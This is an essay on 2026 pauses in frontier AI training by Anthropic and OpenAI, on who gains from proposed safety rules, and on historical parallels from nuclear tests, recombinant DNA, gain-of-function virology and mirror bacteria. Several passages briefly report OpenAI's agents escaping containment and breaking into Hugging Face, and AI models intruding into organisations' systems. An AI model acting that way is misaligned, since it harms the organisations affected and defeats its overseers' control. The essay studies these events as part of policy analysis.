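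OpenAI's September pause was also hard for the public to track. The company announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, so for three weeks people could have believed that the pause was still on. A developer could fix much of this with little effort by telling its embedded evaluators the planned restart date and conditions, and letting them report whether it kept to both.

Both companies also kept releasing products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. GPT-6 Astra was in public use by 12 September, when Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded its withdrawal unless OpenAI could guarantee it was safe. These releases are compatible with real delays, since a company can sell models it has already trained while it postpones the next one. But they do mean the companies protected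 their current income and put most of the delay where customers would not yet notice it.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow but suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse but do little about a model that is dangerous while still inside the company, as OpenAI's unreleased model was in July.

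### Who gains from the rules

Critics have long complained that safety rules help the companies that propose them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" through fear. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that the timing of the latest calls to slow down revived the suspicion, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and xAI had raised $20 billion.

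Sincere people can still propose rules that suit them, so each rule's effect on competition is more useful to examine than its proposer's sincerity. Suppose Anthropic were three months ahead. A waiting period for every company would slow them all but make it harder for a rival to overtake Anthropic. A threshold that no company could pass without adequate safeguards would give the others three months to catch up while Anthropic showed that its safeguards were adequate. Amodei has proposed both rules, and the threshold is hard to explain as a way to protect a lead.

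Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports two objections from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company. He says that rules only companies with large legal teams can meet would let the leading companies shut out competitors. This objection is weaker if the rules exempt small companies that use AI or train modest models. He also complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off.

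Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that a draft bill Anthropic was promoting in October would require the Department of Commerce to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a release. The department could act only if a model risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people, and no other part of government could order a halt. The break-in at Hugging Face did far less damage than that, so the department might have struggled to persuade a judge beforehand. The bill would also let a developer pay its own evaluator, provided the payment did not affect the evaluator's independence. The bill dealt with releases, while Amodei now wants the government to have power over training as well.

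### How rivals and governments responded

If Anthropic's example makes other companies more careful, the effect should be visible by now in some of their decisions. OpenAI quickly matched the promise to admit outside evaluators, which supports Amodei's idea of a race to the top. There is less evidence that others copied the delay. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

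Those releases are not conclusive evidence, because Google must have done much of the work on them before Amodei's call, and Amodei did not publicise the pretraining delay until 30 November. Decisions by Google and others on whether to postpone their next large training runs will be better evidence, if the companies disclose them.

Trump rejected a slowdown in September. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". The state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to exclude China from governing AI. That reaction is understandable, since Amodei supports chip restrictions and his plan asks China to cooperate on safety while America tries to stay ahead.

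On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States has also agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure limits the pace of development. The administration's position is therefore that companies should police themselves and America should keep its lead.

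Some members of Congress want far stricter rules. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties, and that Representative Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence. The bill goes further than the 2025 statement, which called for a ban only until its conditions were met. According to Lotz, the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and calls for new restrictions are growing, but so far the states have done most of the regulating.

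### Whether the measures match the danger

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two, and six weeks is about 12 per cent of one year. The delay should also be weighed against the faster pace that METR found. If Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks but worked at twice last year's speed for the rest of the year, it would still make 77 per cent more progress than last year. The actual delay affects only one stage of work on one model, so it slows the company less than a complete six-week stop would.

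Amodei's proposed law would do more. If a company trained two frontier models a year and had to wait 60 to 90 days for each, it would go without its newest model's help for four to six months of the year, though other work could continue. Critics who call Anthropic's measures too weak are right by Amodei's own standard. He would probably agree, since he presents the measures as first steps and says that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

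A defender on LessWrong argues that it would be a mistake for Anthropic to stop alone. The commenter guesses that AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic gets there first and a 60 per cent chance if anyone else does, which assumes that Anthropic really is safer. Even on these figures, a delay that cut Anthropic's chance of being first by five percentage points would raise the overall risk by only one point. If Anthropic still had a 40 per cent chance of being first, it could offset that by lowering the risk from its own AI by 2.5 points. The commenter's argument is a good one against giving up altogether, but it leaves plenty of room for a delay of six weeks or longer.

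### What caution has cost

The largest sacrifice Anthropic has described came earlier, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Neither source gives a dollar figure for the loss.

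OpenAI says that its stricter security caused significant costs and delays to research, and that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it gives no figure for either. Its new monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. These burdens are plausible, but OpenAI has some reason to emphasise them because it wants all its rivals to follow the same rules.

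Anthropic's share price makes it hard to believe that investors thought the delay would ruin the company, but it doesn't show whether they expected the delay to cost anything. The company sold its shares at $83, and the price fell below that in the week before Amodei's essay. On the day he published it, the shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45. But MSCI, whose stock indexes many funds copy, was adding Anthropic at the close of trading that day, so those funds had to buy the shares. Investors could also have read about the delay in the prospectus a month earlier.

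Nobody can know how these companies would have done without the pauses. The cases also come from two rich developers at the front of the field, and most of the pauses lasted weeks. A company with less money or a smaller lead might lose much more by pausing. Outsiders also cannot count the times a developer considered stopping and decided against it. Anthropic's decision in January could be more informative if its safety work is unfinished and a rival has just released a better model, because the company would then have to choose between its own standard and its competitive position.

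## Earlier technologies: decisions made before the danger was understood

Like AI developers, physicists and biologists have had to decide whether to go ahead with work that might cause a catastrophe before they fully understood the danger, and some of them stopped. Their experience offers evidence about when people manage to hold back and how far to trust experts who have calculated that a danger is small, though it can't be used to measure how dangerous AI is.

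### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released could heat the surrounding air until more nuclei fused, and the fire might spread around the planet. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the bomb, was concerned about this by 1942.

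Teller and two colleagues wrote up the calculation in a 1946 report, a year after the first test. At each temperature, they compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose energy as radiation. Where they lacked measurements, they made pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts. The losses always exceeded the gains. The ratio was lowest, about 1.6 to 1, at a temperature above 100 billion degrees.

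According to the report passage quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, reaching such a temperature would take a far larger bomb than any then under consideration, and even with such a bomb, a further loss of energy would stop the reaction. But the report also called more work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

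The risk the scientists would have accepted is less clear. In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped if the odds of disaster had exceeded about three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, nine times stricter. Nautilus says only that the scientists' estimate "allegedly" met the limit. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, called the disaster "incredibly impossible". The 1946 report's ratio of losses to gains is not a probability, so it is not comparable with Compton's limit.

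If Compton did accept a three-in-a-million risk, the expected loss was about 7,000 lives in a world of 2.3 billion people. A few scientists and officials made the decision in secret. Bunk's *How do you end up nervously joking about maybe ending the world?* doubts that ordinary people would have agreed to even a very small risk, and explains the scientists' willingness largely by wartime competition. They had feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but they went ahead with the test two months after Germany surrendered, which shows that a race can keep people working after their original reason for it has gone.

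### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. The probability we need is:

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* given *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* given not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

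Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Then:

*P*(*X*) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change it.

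A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is much harder to estimate. If it were also one in a billion, the overall risk would stay at one in a billion. The formula therefore can't show that an experiment is dangerous, but it accounts for the risk that remains if the argument is wrong, which a reassuring report leaves out.

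Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation, on the grounds that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space without destroying the stars. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3 per cent.

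In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the safety argument relied partly on the Earth's survival, which anyone able to ask the question was bound to observe, however high the risk. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year. The collider was probably safe, but its operators had relied on a faulty argument.

The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider was stronger. It argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate, that if stable ones were dangerous, those formed elsewhere would probably be dangerous too, and that old stars would already have been destroyed if such black holes grew quickly. Three fully independent arguments, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing, would all fail only once in a billion cases. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that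 a physicist involved spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ (a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one), but no human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

Weapons designers made a far more harmful mistake on 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test of a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. They predicted an explosion equal to 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT and got 15 million. According to Ord and colleagues, they had overlooked the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were leading experts who knew the stakes, yet the explosion was nearly twice as large as their highest prediction. An error of that proportion would have exceeded the narrowest margin in the atmospheric calculation, though that calculation was designed to exaggerate the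 danger.

The formula matters less for most AI forecasts, because they are already high. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster "very far from tiny". Adding one in a million to 10 per cent makes almost no difference. But if a developer's safety case put the risk at one in a million, the chance of a flaw in the case would matter more than that estimate. The same reasoning applies to confident predictions of doom. If an argument gives a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe but has a 50 per cent chance of being flawed, and the risk would otherwise be 5 per cent, the overall estimate is 50 per cent.

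### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, though nobody could say how likely that was. Berg put off the experiment.

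In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but researchers appear to have complied.

About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most research on recombinant DNA could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would require sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would still have to wait.

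The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this advice into rules in 1976. It relaxed them in stages from the late 1970s, as researchers gained experience and tested some of the fears directly. In one set of experiments, bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse virus were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. The rules were still in force in August 2026, when NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a broader policy.

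The moratorium delayed most researchers' work by months, and some by longer, but it did not stop the field. American regulators approved insulin from genetically modified bacteria in 1982. The moratorium is a good example of a pause that people used to design precautions and lifted when they learned more. It is less clear that the pause prevented harm, because the feared experiments might have been harmless anyway. Asilomar was also mainly a meeting of scientists about their own work, and they largely set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

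### The pause on making viruses more dangerous

In 2011 two research teams changed a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The researchers hoped to learn which natural mutations to watch for. Critics feared that such a virus could escape and start a pandemic.

In October 2014, the American government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air. It also asked researchers already doing such work to stop. Both steps followed safety lapses with anthrax and flu samples at the government's own laboratories. The pause first affected about 20 projects, some of which later received exemptions.

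Experts' estimates of the danger differed by a factor of millions. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory carried between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies, replied that such an accident should happen less than once in 33 billion years. The two sides made different assumptions about how often a worker would become infected and pass the virus on, and a reader cannot see those assumptions in a single probability.

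The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing risky proposals one at a time. The three-year pause had produced a study of the risks and a review procedure, but no agreement on the odds. The Covid-19 pandemic, which some people blame on a laboratory, revived the dispute. In May 2025 President Trump ordered new restrictions. Two days later, NIH stopped considering new grants for such work, and in June it said it would suspend existing ones (Reason, 2025).

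The suspension halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (Huxiu, 2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so stopping those projects probably did much less to prevent a pandemic than stopping work on flu.

In July, the United States Government (2026) replaced case-by-case approval of the most dangerous work with a ban on federal funding for it. The ban covers research that could both achieve one of seven listed outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily or resist treatment, and seriously harm society. An independent body must review borderline proposals, and anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The ban doesn't cover privately funded research, and reaching all such work would require further legislation, according to a summary by the law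 firm Jones Day (2026).

Even supporters of stricter controls have doubts. Lipsitch, quoted in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), thinks officials could apply the policy too permissively or too restrictively. The American Society for Microbiology warns in a statement (ASM, 2026) that the restrictions will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

The 2014 pause covered only three kinds of virus, so it was fairly clear who had to stop, but it left out other dangerous organisms. The 2026 policy covers any biological agent, and researchers must judge for themselves whether their work might qualify. People writing rules for AI face a similar choice. The 2023 open letter's proposed limit, set at the power of GPT-4, was clear, but it would have stopped many models that turned out to be manageable.

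### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things mostly use only one. Proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says it may become possible in ten to 30 years.

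In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that they would be safe. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise them, and so might the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that a 299-page technical study accompanied the warning, and that several of the scientists had hoped to create mirror organisms until they examined the danger.

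The danger from mirror bacteria is still uncertain. They would find fewer usable nutrients, and British scientific advisers have noted that the bacteria's reversed structure might make it harder for them to infect ordinary cells, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report. Researchers can test mirror molecules, but to test a whole mirror bacterium they would have to create the organism they fear.

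The warning has been well received. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" with that judgement. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. But Huxiu reported in September that no government had passed a law against the research, and that some scientists thought a ban premature.

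Agreement among most scientists may not be enough to prevent the creation of mirror life. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a RAND study, according to which some people might still try because they reject the warnings, think they can control the organism or want a weapon. The study recommends that the United States work with China and other scientific powers on shared restraint and monitoring. It concludes that rules that adapt as people learn would offer little protection, because there may be few warning signs before the first organism exists and no way to contain it afterwards. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit for AI would have the same weakness if the first dangerous model appeared without warning.

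Restraint has required little sacrifice so far. Mirror molecules could lead to long-lasting drugs, and the scientists calling for restraint want that research to continue. They are asking colleagues to give up a distant goal that few people would pay for.

### How AI differs

| Case | Who could do it | Commercial reward | Could experts calculate the danger? | Checking compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
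| Atmospheric ignition | One secret American project, with rivals suspected | None | Yes, from physics | Impossible for outsiders |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Many university laboratories | Still distant | No, but they could test some fears | Funders, journals and colleagues |
| More dangerous viruses | Specialised laboratories | Small | Estimates differed by a factor of millions | Easier with public funding |
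| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Small | Only partly | Monitoring of research and supplies |
| Frontier AI | Several companies, mainly in America and China | Very large | No accepted method | Large data centres are visible, but their use is not |

Commercial reward is probably the most important difference between Asilomar and AI. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the two and argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial ones rarely do. This overstates the contrast a little, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed work to their own disadvantage. But a biologist who broke the moratorium in 1974 could gain little without publishing the results, which would have exposed the breach, whereas an AI company can profit from a better model without revealing its training methods.

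Governments also had the power to stop most of the biological work by simply cutting its funding. They have no such power over AI companies that raise their own money, so they would need laws, licences or control of chips. In one respect AI is easier to police than biology, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, while a small laboratory can hide a dangerous experiment.

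The danger from AI is also harder to calculate than the danger of atmospheric ignition was. Teller and his colleagues could use well-tested physics to set an upper limit on how much energy the air would release. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a more capable model will behave. Their position is closer to that of biologists in 1974, who could begin with contained experiments and relax the rules if the results were good. That approach depends on containment, which failed when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face.

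### Why survival proves little

Humanity has survived nuclear tests, genetic engineering and particle colliders, but that is only weak evidence that such bets carry little risk. If four bets each carried a 10 per cent risk of extinction, humanity would still survive all four about two times in three.

Judging the next bet by the earlier ones assumes that it resembles them. We now have good reason to think the properties of nitrogen made it impossible for the first atomic bomb to ignite the atmosphere. We can therefore learn very little from that test about whether people can control a superintelligent AI.

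The record is also biased, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom found in the collider analysis. If 1,000 planets each took a gamble with an even chance of extinction, historians on the 500 or so that survived could all write that the worriers had been wrong. They would write the same if the gamble had been perfectly safe. Philosophers disagree about how much to discount survival as evidence of safety, but nobody should treat it like an ordinary run of successes, in which failures would also have left records.

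Evidence that doesn't depend on our survival is more useful. Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation. If planet-destroying disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late.

Smaller accidents are another source of evidence, because people survive them and can count them. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether the reasoning behind a risk estimate also predicts the right number of lesser disasters. In 2026, a safety argument for AI would have failed this check if it implied that models would almost never break into real organisations' systems.
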